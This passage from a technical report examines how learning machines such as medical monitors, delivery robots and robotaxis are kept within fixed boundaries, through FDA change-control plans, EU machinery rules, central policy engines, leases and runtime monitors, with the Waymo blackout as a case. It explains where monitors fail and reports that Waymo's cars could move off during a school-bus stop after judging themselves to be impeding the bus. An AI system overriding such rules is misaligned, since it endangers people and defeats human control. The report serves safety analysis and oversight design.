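Regulators traditionally approve a device as it is on the day of approval, so a manufacturer that later makes an important change to the software has to apply again. This is slow if the software is a model that improves with every batch of data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, now lets manufacturers apply once for a device and a set of future changes. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025) explains how. An earlier final version dates from December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024).

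The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the two together. This works for all three main routes to the US market: 510(k) clearance for devices similar to one already on sale, De Novo classification for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval for the riskiest. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, describe the plan's three parts:

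- **Description of modifications:** a list of specific, limited and verifiable changes, such as better accuracy or support for a new input device, and how often they may occur.
- **Modification protocol:** for each change, the data the company will use, the parts of the model it may retrain, the tests and acceptance criteria, and the way it will install, monitor and if necessary reverse the update.
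- **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all changes together, including the risk of bias against some groups of patients.

One of the FDA's examples is a patient monitor that the manufacturer retrains to reduce false alarms. The protocol for such a monitor would also need to limit missed emergencies, because a monitor that never sounded would have no false alarms but would miss every emergency. It would also need to compare every version with the original. If each version were compared only with the one before, and could miss 1 percentage point more emergencies, ten approved updates could raise the share missed by 10 points. Assessing the changes in combination should also reveal this increase.

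A plan must state whether each change is manual or automatic, and whether it is global, reaching every device, or local, reaching one site or one patient. For the patient monitor, the four combinations might look like this:

| | Global change | Local change |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | Engineers retrain the model and release it to all monitors | Engineers retrain the model for one hospital |
| **Automatic** | A program retrains the model, tests it and releases it to all monitors | A monitor adjusts its own model to one patient |

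Only global changes keep the monitors alike. Automatic local change is on-device training, and it can produce a different model for each patient. The guidance allows a plan to include it, although Brown and Szewczyk advise companies to consult the FDA early about automatic or local adaptation. This does not mean that any device on the market works this way. Readers can check the public summary of each device, which should describe its authorised plan in general terms.

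Some changes fall outside any plan. The device must keep its intended use and, generally, the medical conditions for which the FDA cleared it. The patient monitor may give fewer false alarms, but it may not start predicting another condition. A program that examines skin lesions may work with more smartphones whose cameras meet minimum specifications, but adding thermal images or offering the program directly to patients requires a new application. Most changes to the plan itself also require one.

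In the smartphone example, mixed hardware is a planned change. But the phones that Cidon and colleagues tested gave different results, which suggests that a minimum specification would not be enough without the tests in the protocol.

The guidance is not binding, but an authorised plan becomes part of the device's official description. A company that follows the plan exactly records the change in its quality system and does not need to apply again. If it departs from the plan, it may be selling what US law calls an adulterated or misbranded device.

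The FDA approves a method for producing future versions, because those versions do not exist when it reviews the plan. For a manual global update, the company can apply the method in its laboratory and test the model that all devices will receive. A monitor that adapts to a patient has to apply the method itself, including testing the new model and deciding whether to go back to an earlier one. Each monitor would need to store its own earlier models, because no central copy would match them.

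### The EU Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive, sets requirements that a machine must meet before sale, including some for machines that change after sale. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the official text as consolidated on 29 May 2026.

The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on machinery* (2023), as adopted, leaves out much of the robotics in public streets and airspace. It excludes aircraft, including drones, and motor vehicles that come under EU vehicle approval, so it will not govern a typical robotaxi. Recital 17, one of the numbered paragraphs that explain the law's purpose, includes road vehicles that no specific EU law covers yet, but leaves out the risks of driving on public roads. A delivery robot would probably fall into this category. The regulation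 would then cover a hand caught in the robot's lid more clearly than a collision at a crossing.

The regulation attaches two sets of rules to "self-evolving behaviour" but does not define the phrase. Annex I lists products that need a special assessment. Part A of the list includes components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and show "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. A third party, known as a notified body, must assess everything in Part A, as the European Parliament's official summary, *Regulation on machinery products*, confirms. A machine with a built-in system needs this assessment only for that system, and a component that has already passed does not need another assessment when a manufacturer installs it.

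Learning puts a machine in Part A only if the learned part performs a safety function, meaning one that reduces a risk and whose failure could increase it. A delivery robot would fall under Part A if a learning component decided when to brake for people, but not if it only planned routes and the emergency brake was simple and unchanging. This gives manufacturers a reason to keep learned software out of the functions that protect people.

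Annex III contains the safety requirements themselves, and several apply even if the learned part has no safety function:

- **Foreseeable change:** before sale, the manufacturer must assess hazards that could arise from the intended evolution of the machine's behaviour.
- **Task and movement space:** the control system of a self-evolving, autonomous machine must not cause actions beyond the machine's defined task and movement space.
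- **Learned settings:** neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, and this includes changes during a learning phase.
- **Correction:** people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- **Records:** software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines must allow recording of data on their safety-related decisions, which the manufacturer keeps for a year. For machines generally, a log of interventions and of new safety software versions must run for five years after each upload.

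The rule on learned settings would forbid the rise in the braking threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 in the park, but would let a robot learn that one route is usually quicker than another. For changes between these cases, the manufacturer has to judge which "could" be hazardous. This is hard with a neural network, where a single weight may affect many decisions. The records are available to authorities only on a reasoned request, to show that the machine conforms. They help to establish what a robot did, usually afterwards.

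The limit on task and movement space is the closest to the kind of fixed boundary this report covers. Rule 2 of the invented fleet, which keeps robots inside the mapped service area, is such a limit. Mahler (2024) points out in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* that such limits are difficult in practice because the user, rather than the manufacturer, often decides what a robot should do and where. If a hospital sends its transport robot to a new wing or fits it with another arm, the permitted space has to change too. Mahler expects technical standards to settle how. Until they do, an operator could satisfy the wording by setting a space so large that it barely restricts the robot.

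The regulation also treats planned change more leniently than unplanned change. A "substantial modification" is one that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and that requires certain new protective measures. Whoever makes such a modification must have the machine's conformity assessed again. If the manufacturer planned for the machine to learn, that learning does not count as a substantial modification, so the original risk assessment has to cover it. Mahler is concerned that learned behaviour may go beyond what the manufacturer foresaw in that assessment.

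The requirements are mandatory, but if the state of the art does not allow a manufacturer to meet their objectives, Annex III requires the manufacturer to come as close as possible. A machine can therefore comply with the law without an absolute guarantee that it will stay within its space.

According to Mahler, a learned safety function that needs third-party assessment under this regulation also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which adds further duties. He wrote before the EU's 2026 AI omnibus amended that act, so the two laws may no longer be linked in this way.

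### Does a frozen model count as self-evolving?

Most deployed models are apparently frozen. If "self-evolving behaviour" includes them, a camera system that stops a machine when it recognises a person needs third-party assessment under Part A, even though its weights never change after sale.

*Die neue Maschinen Verordnung* (2026), a German-language slide deck from the Austrian metalworking industry's Metalltechnische Industrie, states that fully trained AI falls outside these categories, citing recital 55. *MVO und Product Compliance* (2026), a German-language slide deck from the law firm Osborne Clarke, appears to take the same view and also excludes systems that cannot learn or develop.

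Intertek reads the phrase more broadly, to cover any learned behaviour, whenever the learning took place. A frozen neural network still reacts to patterns that no programmer wrote down, and its reactions can be hard to predict. Intertek sells testing and certification, so it would gain business from this reading, while manufacturers would save money under the narrow one.

The recitals give some support to both readings. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen network meets the first condition, but it is less clear whether it meets the second, because engineers trained it instead of programming its responses. Recital 54 justifies the stricter assessment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network can have all four. The broad reading therefore fits the legislators'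 reasons better, but the narrow reading is closer to the ordinary meaning of "self-evolving", which does not naturally describe a network that stays the same.

Official guidance may narrow the dispute but cannot end it. According to European Commission minutes, a revised guide is due by 20 January 2027, the day the regulation starts to apply. The Commission said at the meeting that the guide would offer examples and good practice, and that binding interpretation is a matter for the Court of Justice.

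The answer matters less for some products, such as protective devices that detect people, which Part B of Annex I lists separately whether or not they learn. The Commission told the meeting that a Part B product still needs third-party assessment if it is not fully covered by harmonised standards, the official technical standards that manufacturers can follow to show compliance. A frozen person detector sold as a separate component could therefore need an outside assessment anyway. The dispute matters more for systems that a manufacturer builds into its own machine.

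The narrow reading makes some sense where divergence is the concern, because a frozen model stays the same on every device that runs it, so one assessment remains relevant for as long as that version is in use. The broad reading addresses a different worry, that even the original model may behave in ways its makers did not expect, which freezing the weights does not prevent.

### Testing an approved range of change on each device

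An approved plan sets a range within which devices may change. What that range restricts determines whether anyone can test that a particular device has stayed within it.

A range for a single setting is easy to check. If a robot's braking threshold may vary between 0.45 and 0.55, the robot can reject any update outside those limits. The same idea works poorly for a whole neural network. Engineers can limit how far the weights w move from their original values w₀ by requiring ‖w − w₀‖ ≤ ε, and a device can calculate this distance. In a model with one layer, whose score is w·x, this also restricts behaviour, because the score changes by at most ε‖x‖. With ε = 0.1 and an input of length 2, the score changes by at most 0.2, so a decision with a margin of 0.5 stays the same. In a deep network, later layers can enlarge the change. If each of ten layers doubles it, the worst case is about 1,000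 times larger, and the limit on the weights no longer guarantees that most decisions stay the same.

A range can instead set limits on performance, as the acceptance criteria in the FDA's plans do. The device could then run a stored set of test scenes after every update. Running 5,000 recorded scenes at a tenth of a second each takes a little over eight minutes, and a robot can do this while it charges. If the update passes, the device keeps it. Otherwise, the device restores the previous weights.

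Such a test has weaknesses that a laboratory can handle more easily. If an unsafe update has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the robot tries a different unsafe update on each of 20 nights, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, assuming the results are independent. The stored scenes also come from elsewhere, although the robot adapted because its own streets are different. It could add scenes from those streets, but somebody would have to label them correctly, and a robot that labels them itself may repeat its mistakes.

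Standards give little help so far. According to a second article by Intertek (2025), engineers lack mature tools and harmonised standards for validating behaviour that evolves. Two established machine-safety standards, ISO 13849 and IEC 62061, are designed for behaviour that engineers can define, trace and repeat. In January 2025 the Commission asked the European standards bodies to cover AI-powered safety features, and the notified bodies have set up a working group on them. For a device that learns locally, an approved performance range is therefore still largely a promise by the manufacturer. The review of the manufacturer's method and the records that an authority can demand later give the promise some support, but nobody has tested the exact model the device runs.

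A limit on actions is easier to test, because a component separate from the planner can enforce it. For example, a fixed program can compare the robot's position with the mapped service area and stop the wheels near the edge. The program applies the same check whether or not the planner has been retrained. Engineers can test the program once for each hardware type, and staff can drive each robot up to a marked line to see whether it stops.

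Even this program depends on the condition of the individual robot. The distance at which it had to start braking was 0.53 m with new tyres and 0.79 m with worn ones. A robot can measure this distance each morning by braking hard in an empty part of the depot. If it needs more room than the program assumes, the operator can lower its speed limit or send it for repair before it goes near people.

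## Why a central server cannot check every decision

An operator who cannot test every version of a planner might instead have a server judge the actions it proposes. The argument's third premise is that the server will sometimes be too slow or unreachable.

### The case for a central policy engine

Kaptein and colleagues make a detailed case for judging every action in one place. In symbols, their policy function is

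π(A, P, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]

where A is the agent's identity, P its path so far, s* the proposed action and Σ the shared state. The result is the probability of a violation. For Rule 3, which bars the invented fleet's robots from closed streets, s* might be a turn into Mill Street and Σ the current list of closures. The function returns 1 if Mill Street is on the list and 0 if it is not.

A policy engine evaluates all the policies before the agent acts and combines the results:

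v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

Two policies that return 0.1 and 0.2 give v = 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. Depending on v, the engine allows the action, pauses it (for instance to ask a person) or blocks it. Ten policies that each return only 0.05 give a combined score of 0.40, so the engine may block an action that no single policy would have stopped.

This design has several advantages. The policies are deterministic even though the agents are not, so an auditor can re-enter the recorded inputs and get the same decision. A new policy applies to every agent at once. The engine can also catch a forbidden sequence of permitted steps, which ordinary access control misses because it checks only who is acting and the type of action.

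The paper reports no experiments, but it describes one product for office agents, from Kyvvu, the company where two of the three authors work. The product updates its shared state with a lag, and Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss violations when many agents act at once.

A robot without a connection still has three of the four inputs: its own identity, the route it has taken and the action its planner proposes. It lacks only the current shared state. Six of the paper's eight example policies do not use shared state, so a device with an up-to-date copy of those six could evaluate them itself. The same is true of Rules 1 and 2. Under a wholly central check, however, every action has to wait for the server.

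### Delay

A car on a motorway at 30 m/s covers 6 m during a round trip of 200 milliseconds. Connections to remote staff can be slower. *Advice not control the role of remote assistance* (2026), from Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo, reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to the company's American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A round trip therefore takes roughly 300 or 500 milliseconds, in which the same car covers 9 or 15 m, and the time a person needs to think adds to that. Waymo's remote staff advise its cars and do not approve each use of the brakes.

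How long a vehicle can afford to wait depends on the gap in front of it. If it travels at speed v, can brake at a and has a gap g to an obstacle, it must start braking within

t = (g − v²/2a) / v

A car at 13.4 m/s (30 mph) that brakes at 6 m/s² needs 15 m to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 20 m ahead, the car can wait about 0.38 seconds before braking, so a server's answer would arrive in time if it took 300 milliseconds but not if it took 500. Slow robots have the same problem because they drive closer to people. A delivery robot with good tyres needs 0.53 m to stop from 1.78 m/s, so if a person is 1 m ahead, it can wait only 0.26 seconds.

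Occasional long delays matter more in a large fleet. Suppose each of 2,000 robots asks the server for approval ten times a second, and one reply in 10,000 takes longer than a second. The fleet then gets an average of two late replies every second.

A server could approve the next ten seconds of driving in advance, but that approval could not account for a child who runs out in the third second. A robot at the corner of Mill Street, however, can wait a minute for permission to enter, even if that makes its parcel late. Delay therefore rules out central checks for sudden hazards, but not for decisions that a robot can safely postpone.

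The American robotaxi industry seems to have no common limit on delay. Senator Markey's office (2026) questioned the companies and found that delays varied and that each company appeared to decide for itself what delay was unsafe. All the companies claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice from remote staff. The senator's office doubts this, citing a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car. If the claim is true, the car makes the final decision.

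### Answering without current information

A mobile connection that works 99.9% of the time fails for almost nine hours a year. In a fleet of 2,000 robots, an average of two would be offline at any moment. A second mobile network would greatly reduce that number if the two networks failed independently, but a power cut can disable both.

Suppose the server and a robot each have a copy of the list of closed streets when the connection drops. The city then closes Mill Street, and the server updates its copy. When the robot reaches Mill Street, its software can either rely on the old list, which is now wrong, or withhold permission to enter until the connection returns. Unless the robot can see a barrier, it cannot do better, because everything it can observe is the same whether or not the city has closed the street.

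Computer scientists call this trade-off the CAP theorem. Eric Brewer proposed it in 2000, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved a version of it in 2002. While a network is split, a system that keeps copies of the same data in several places cannot both answer every request and guarantee that every answer reflects the latest change. Faster computers do not help, because a computer on one side of the split cannot receive changes made on the other.

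The operator has to decide in advance whether a robot may act when the server doesn't answer. The check fails open if it may and fails closed if it may not. Kaptein and colleagues consider failing closed the only acceptable default wherever regulations demand a guarantee, and they recommend treating a request as blocked if no answer arrives in time.

For a robot, the result of failing closed depends on where it is when permission runs out. Stopping at the corner of Mill Street does little harm, but if the robot stops halfway across a road, a car may hit it, even though it obeys Rule 3 in both cases. The default therefore has to depend on the action. Entering a new street can fail closed, but the robot should still be able to leave a crossing without the server, using its own sensors and brakes to protect people nearby.

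### Leases and outdated permissions

A lease is a permission that expires unless somebody renews it. Cary Gray and David Cheriton described leases in 1989 as a way to keep copies of files consistent across several computers. The charging station's offline payment tokens work similarly.

In the invented fleet, the server could send each connected robot a new signed list of closed streets every few seconds, each with an expiry time. A robot that loses its connection may use its last list until it expires. After that, the robot may not enter another street until it reconnects.

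Suppose the leases last one hour and the city closes Mill Street at noon. The server sends the closure to every robot it can reach. The other robots' leases run out by 1 p.m., so the operator can promise the city that no robot will enter the street after 1 p.m., plus a small margin for errors in the robots' clocks. A robot still can't verify that its list is current, but the lease limits how long it may act on an old one.

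A longer lease keeps the robots working through longer outages, but it also lets them act on older information. Suppose the mobile network fails citywide for three hours, and the city closes one street every two hours on average. The table compares two leases.

| During the three-hour outage | One-hour lease | 24-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| Time in which each robot may not enter another street | 2 hours | None |
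| The same, added up over 2,000 robots | 4,000 hours | None |
| Average number of new closures before the leases expire or the network returns | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Average total time for which robots wrongly treat closed streets as open | 0.25 street-hours | 2.25 street-hours |

The last row follows from rt²/2, where r is the number of closures per hour and t is how long the robots keep using the old list. A closure can come at any point in that period, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the period. Tripling the period therefore multiplies the exposure by nine. In a longer outage, the 24-hour lease would let a robot use a list up to a day old.

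An operator might prefer the 24-hour lease if its streets are mostly closed for wet paint, but losing two hours of deliveries is the better choice if they are closed for open trenches. The operator can also set different leases for different facts, such as a day for the service area map, which rarely changes, and an hour for closures.

To be practical, a lease must last somewhat longer than the ordinary gaps in coverage. A server can easily renew 2,000 leases once a minute, which takes only 33 messages a second, but a robot that spends 90 seconds in an underpass would lose a one-minute lease on every trip.

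In a citywide outage, all the leases also expire at about the same time. If the robots stopped then, 2,000 of them would be standing wherever they happened to be. A robot should instead use the last part of its lease to reach a place where it can wait without blocking anyone.

### Operator load

If 2,000 robots each send ten proposals a second, a group of servers should be able to check all 20,000 against a list of rules every second. The load becomes an obstacle when people have to answer the proposals.

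Suppose the operator has 2,000 robots and 40 remote staff, who can each handle 30 requests an hour, or 1,200 in total. On a normal day each robot asks for help once every five hours, so 400 requests arrive per hour and the staff are idle two-thirds of the time. If something unusual happens and each robot asks twice an hour, 4,000 requests arrive per hour and the backlog grows by 2,800 an hour.

After one hour, a robot at the end of the queue must wait 2 hours and 20 minutes. Even if demand immediately falls back to 400 an hour, the staff can reduce the backlog by only 800 an hour, so they need three and a half hours to clear it. Keeping up with the surge would have required 134 people, about ten times as many as on a normal day.

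Robots in one city share its weather, roadworks and power supply, so they can all need help at once. If they got into difficulty independently, the number of requests per hour would typically vary by about √400 = 20, and a surge to 1,200 would practically never happen.

Waiting robots may also create more requests by blocking other robots. If every ten requests lead to five more, those five lead to another 2.5 on average, and so on, for a total of twenty. If every ten lead to ten more, the requests keep coming even after the original cause is gone.

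### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune reported. That was nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark in many districts. Waymo operated about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Just over 800 of them entered the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., a Waymo spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco.

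Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's account of the outage, a car may also request confirmation of its choice from a remote assistant. The assistant sends advice but does not steer the car. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

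The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that Saturday. Waymo's Chinmay Jain later told the city's elected supervisors that the cars mostly had no trouble at first. As the blackout continued into the evening, more cars requested confirmation, the answers took longer, and some cars stayed at intersections while they waited, which added to the traffic jams.

Supervisor Bilal Mahmood said at a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that data Waymo submitted to the state regulator show 1,593 stoppages in the area affected by San Francisco's December power outage. Each lasted at least two minutes, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). Only about 800 cars were in the area, so each stopped about twice on average. The SFCTA, the county transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both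 report more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure must count stops rather than cars.

The SFCTA also reports at least 63 manual retrievals, including at least two by first responders. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks made 62 retrievals and first responders made two. By either count, the great majority of the stops ended without a manual retrieval.

According to the SFCTA, stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes. Both the hotline and the service that advised the cars were overloaded, so the city could not easily report which cars were in the way.

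Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that at 4 p.m. that day, Waymo told a newspaper it was still serving the city. At 5:46 p.m., the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire engine. Waymo paused service at 6 p.m., and at 8:24 p.m. the chief executive wrote that all the locations were clear. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

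Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune that this was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. It did not look to him like a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* instead attributes the stops to a 5G network failure that cut the cars off from their base, although it also reports Waymo's statement that the system was overwhelmed. Experts had suspected lost mobile service before Waymo published its explanation. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith speculated that the cars may have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo may have managed its queue so badly that the delays grew beyond what a staff shortage would explain. He noted that some robotaxis were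 blocking others.

The published figures are consistent with more than one cause. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide in early 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. If the number was similar in December and each assistant could answer 30 requests an hour, together they could answer 2,100 an hour. The 1,593 long stops average only about 145 an hour over the eleven hours from noon. The cars probably sent many more requests than that, but Waymo's account does not include the number. The surge in requests may have been very sharp, each answer may have taken much longer than two minutes, or poor connections and queueing may have added to the delays. At the hearing, the company declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

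Many cars stopped in the road while they waited for an answer, whether it was the staff or the network that failed. Billy Riggs, an engineering professor, told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without a mobile connection. Smith wants the technical standard for automated driving to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. He says a system that just pauses in a lane of traffic, where a human driver would not, should arguably be assigned a lower level of automation than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe place by itself.

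Waymo has since changed how its cars handle a blackout. Jain said at the hearing that the company can now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so cars at dark traffic lights do not need to contact remote staff. One message from the server replaces many separate requests. It gives every car the same information, but each car still makes its own decision.

This remedy works only if the message reaches the cars and somebody has prepared for that type of event. In November 2026, Waymo's cars again blocked streets in San Francisco, this time because of flooding, and the company again suspended service there (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

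Other proposals would strengthen the central service. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). A California law required operators to have, by 1 July 2026, a telephone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. More staff would shorten the queue but could not help a car that had lost its connection.

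### Planning for lost contact

In guidance effective 15 July 2026 on AI that runs on or near the device, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that working offline can delay software fixes and oversight, and that autonomous systems may act faster than people can intervene. It advises organisations to make sure that protections on the device keep working without the cloud where connections are unreliable.

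The Centre also tells operators to work out the worst result of an AI failure and to have a safe fallback that does not depend on the AI, such as an emergency stop or a valve that a spring returns to a safe position. People should be able to shut a system down without relying on the AI, and operators should test these controls regularly. The Centre recommends short-lived credentials for access to other systems. These work much like leases, because a device that stays out of contact eventually loses its access.

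Each operator has to decide what a safe fallback is for its own machines. In December 2025, the fallback for Waymo's cars was to stop and ask staff, but this depended on a prompt answer when hundreds of other cars were asking the same staff.

Drone makers have to plan for lost contact because a drone in flight cannot switch off its motors and wait. The European Union's product rules for drones, Delegated Regulation 2019/945, require several classes of small drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost control link or, if that fails, to end the flight with less risk to people in the air and on the ground. The drone might hover for a while in case the link returns, then fly back to its starting point or land where it is. People choose this behaviour before take-off, and the drone carries it out on its own.

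Predictability matters because other pilots and the traffic service cannot query a drone that has lost its link. If they know its return route, they can keep other aircraft clear of it, but they cannot change the drone's plan. Under the U-space rules, a service provider can withdraw a flight authorisation while the drone is in the air, but an operator who has lost the link cannot relay the order. If the authorities have just closed airspace on the return route, the drone will fly through it unless it received the update before the link failed or can detect the hazard itself.

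## Which boundaries a machine can check

A robot that loses its connection can still test the planner's proposals using its own sensors and processor. These tests work best for rules about things the robot can measure. It can compare its speed with a limit hundreds of times a second, but it has no sensor that detects whether it is driving considerately.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting

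In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), the computer scientist Fred Schneider analyzed a monitor that watches one run of a system step by step. Before each step, the monitor can check what the system has done so far and what it is about to do, but it can only intervene by halting the system. Schneider proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens.

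The proof follows from the definition of a safety property. If a requirement P is not a safety property, then some run violates P even though every finite opening stretch of that run could still continue in a way that complies. The monitor can observe only an opening stretch, so it must either halt the system, which may cut off a run that would have complied, or let the violating run continue. A requirement to deliver a parcel with no deadline is an example, because an undelivered parcel could still be delivered later.

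A monitor also can't enforce some safety properties. It can't enforce "deliver within 40 minutes" by halting a robot after 39 minutes, because the halted robot will miss the deadline. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (David Basin and colleagues, 2013) deals with such cases by separating the events that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A robot's monitor can block motor commands, but it can only observe a pedestrian's movements.

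Schneider described his monitors as security automata, which move between states as they read the system's steps. For example, a rule might require a vehicle stopped by a police officer to stay put until the officer waves it on. An automaton enforcing this rule needs two states, "free" and "held". A stop signal moves it from free to held, and a wave moves it back. In the held state, the automaton blocks any command from the planner to drive.

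A monitor of this type also checks one run at a time, so it can't check requirements about how runs compare. For example, a city might want robots to be as patient with pedestrians in a poor district as in a rich one. Only a comparison of many trips could reveal a violation. Schneider pointed out that some rules against leaking secret information have the same form. A single robot's monitor also can't check Rule 4 of the invented fleet, the joint limit on robots in the station square.

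### Monitors that can change actions

Jay Ligatti, Lujo Bauer and David Walker studied more powerful monitors in *Edit Automata* (2005). An edit automaton can suppress actions and insert its own, which lets it enforce some requirements that are not safety properties.

Suppose a delivery robot charges the customer's card and then opens its lid, and the operator wants the lid to open after every charge. A monitor that can only halt the robot cannot guarantee this, because the software might fail just after the charge. An edit automaton can hold back the charge while the robot's software continues as if the payment had gone through. The automaton releases both actions once the software gives the command to open the lid, and if the software never gives it, the customer is not charged.

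Holding actions back works for payments but not for driving. To enforce the requirement that every robot that enters a crossing eventually leaves it, an edit automaton would have to hold back the robot's entry until it was certain that the robot would get across. But the robot has to be on the crossing to detect the traffic it meets there. A monitor that can insert commands can't guarantee that every robot gets across, but if the planner stalls halfway, the monitor can drive the robot on to the far kerb, provided the way is clear.

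Even braking is a form of insertion. In Schneider's theory, a halted system does nothing more, but a delivery robot moving at 1.78 m/s rolls another 0.53 m after its brakes engage. Its monitor must trigger the brakes before a violation is imminent, so in practice it enforces a slightly stricter rule than the written one.

### Observing the relevant fact

A monitor can apply a rule only if it can observe the facts the rule depends on. Let o(s) be what the monitor observes in situation s. Suppose two situations look the same to the monitor, so that o(s₁) = o(s₂), but the rule permits a robot to turn right only in s₁. The monitor must either allow the turn in both situations or block it in both. If it allows the turn, the robot breaks the rule in s₂, and if it blocks the turn, it stops the robot unnecessarily in s₁.

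A monitor that must never let a violation through can therefore permit only the actions that comply in every situation consistent with its observation x:

A(x) = ⋂ S(s), taken over all s with o(s) = x

The fewer situations the monitor can tell apart, the fewer actions remain in A(x). In thick fog, a camera cannot show whether a person is a metre ahead, so the only permitted action may be to stand still. On a crossing, even standing still may be forbidden, and then A(x) is empty.

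Waymo recently filed a recall after a collision in which one of its robotaxis had followed a police officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The two-state automaton would be adequate for this rule if it stayed in the held state until it received a new signal, but it would release the car too early if its input treated the officer's disappearance as permission to go.

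### Boundaries sorted by what they depend on

Boundaries differ in the type of fact that a device needs in order to apply them.

| The boundary depends on | Example | What the device needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine's own state | Stay below 6.4 km/h | A speed sensor | The sensor is faulty or badly calibrated |
| Measured position | Stay inside the service area (a geofence) | A position estimate and a stored map | The estimate is off, or the map is out of date |
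| Recognition of an object or situation | Do not enter a closed lane | Perception software that identifies cones, signs or people | The software misses or misreads something |
| Judgement | Drive considerately | A standard of what other people find reasonable | People disagree about the right answer |

Engineers can usually bound the errors in a machine's measurements of its own state. For example, a robot may calculate its speed by counting wheel turns. As a tyre wears from 200 mm to 196 mm in diameter, the wheel turns about 2% more often over the same distance, so the robot overestimates its speed and stays slightly below the limit. A replacement tyre that is too large would cause the opposite error, but staff can measure the tyre.

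Position estimates also have errors, which the operator can allow for by moving the boundary inwards. Satellite signals that reflect off tall buildings may shift an estimate by tens of metres, so many robots check it against cameras or lidar.

Recognition errors are different because they often can't be measured as a distance. If a system fails to recognise a row of cones, an extra 10 cm of clearance won't help. Developers can lower the threshold at which the software reports a closure, but the car then also avoids open lanes that have a cone beside them.

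Before a machine can check a rule that calls for judgement, an operator has to replace it with something measurable. "Drive considerately" might become "keep 1 m away from people and never stand in front of a door for more than 30 seconds". A robot can obey both rules and still be a nuisance, for instance by following someone down the street at a distance of 1.1 m.

A judgement can also override an otherwise checkable rule. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a defect report that Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo had designed its system to avoid getting in the way of buses, and *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that a car could move off if its software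 classified it as impeding the bus. The software could trade off the rule "stay stopped while the lights flash" against another goal, so the rule was not a fixed boundary.

Waymo updated the software in November 2025. A year later, according to The Straits Times, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, after most of the reported violations occurred with it installed.

### Rules 1 to 3 of the invented fleet

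Rule 1 requires that a robot always be able to stop before it reaches a person. The robot's speed and braking rate are part of its own state, but to measure its distance to a person, it has to recognise people.

The operator can avoid most of the need to recognize objects by making the rule broader. If the robot must be able to stop before reaching anything solid, a distance sensor can measure the gap, and no software has to tell people from lamp posts. The robot will then also brake for cardboard boxes, which will slow some deliveries.

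Even the broader version needs an assumption about how people move. If someone steps out of a doorway 0.4 m ahead of a robot that needs 0.53 m to stop, the robot breaks Rule 1 at that instant, and no monitor could have prevented the step. The monitor could have slowed the robot to 1.5 m/s near the doorway, so that it could stop in 0.375 m. But a person can also appear 0.2 m ahead, so the operator has to decide which appearances the rule should cover.

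Rule 2 keeps robots inside the mapped service area and depends on measured position. If the position estimate could be wrong by 3 m and the check takes 0.1 seconds to act, the robot travels 0.18 m during that delay and needs another 0.53 m to brake. The check therefore has to begin stopping the robot about 3.7 m inside the edge, and the operator loses a strip of that width all around the service area.

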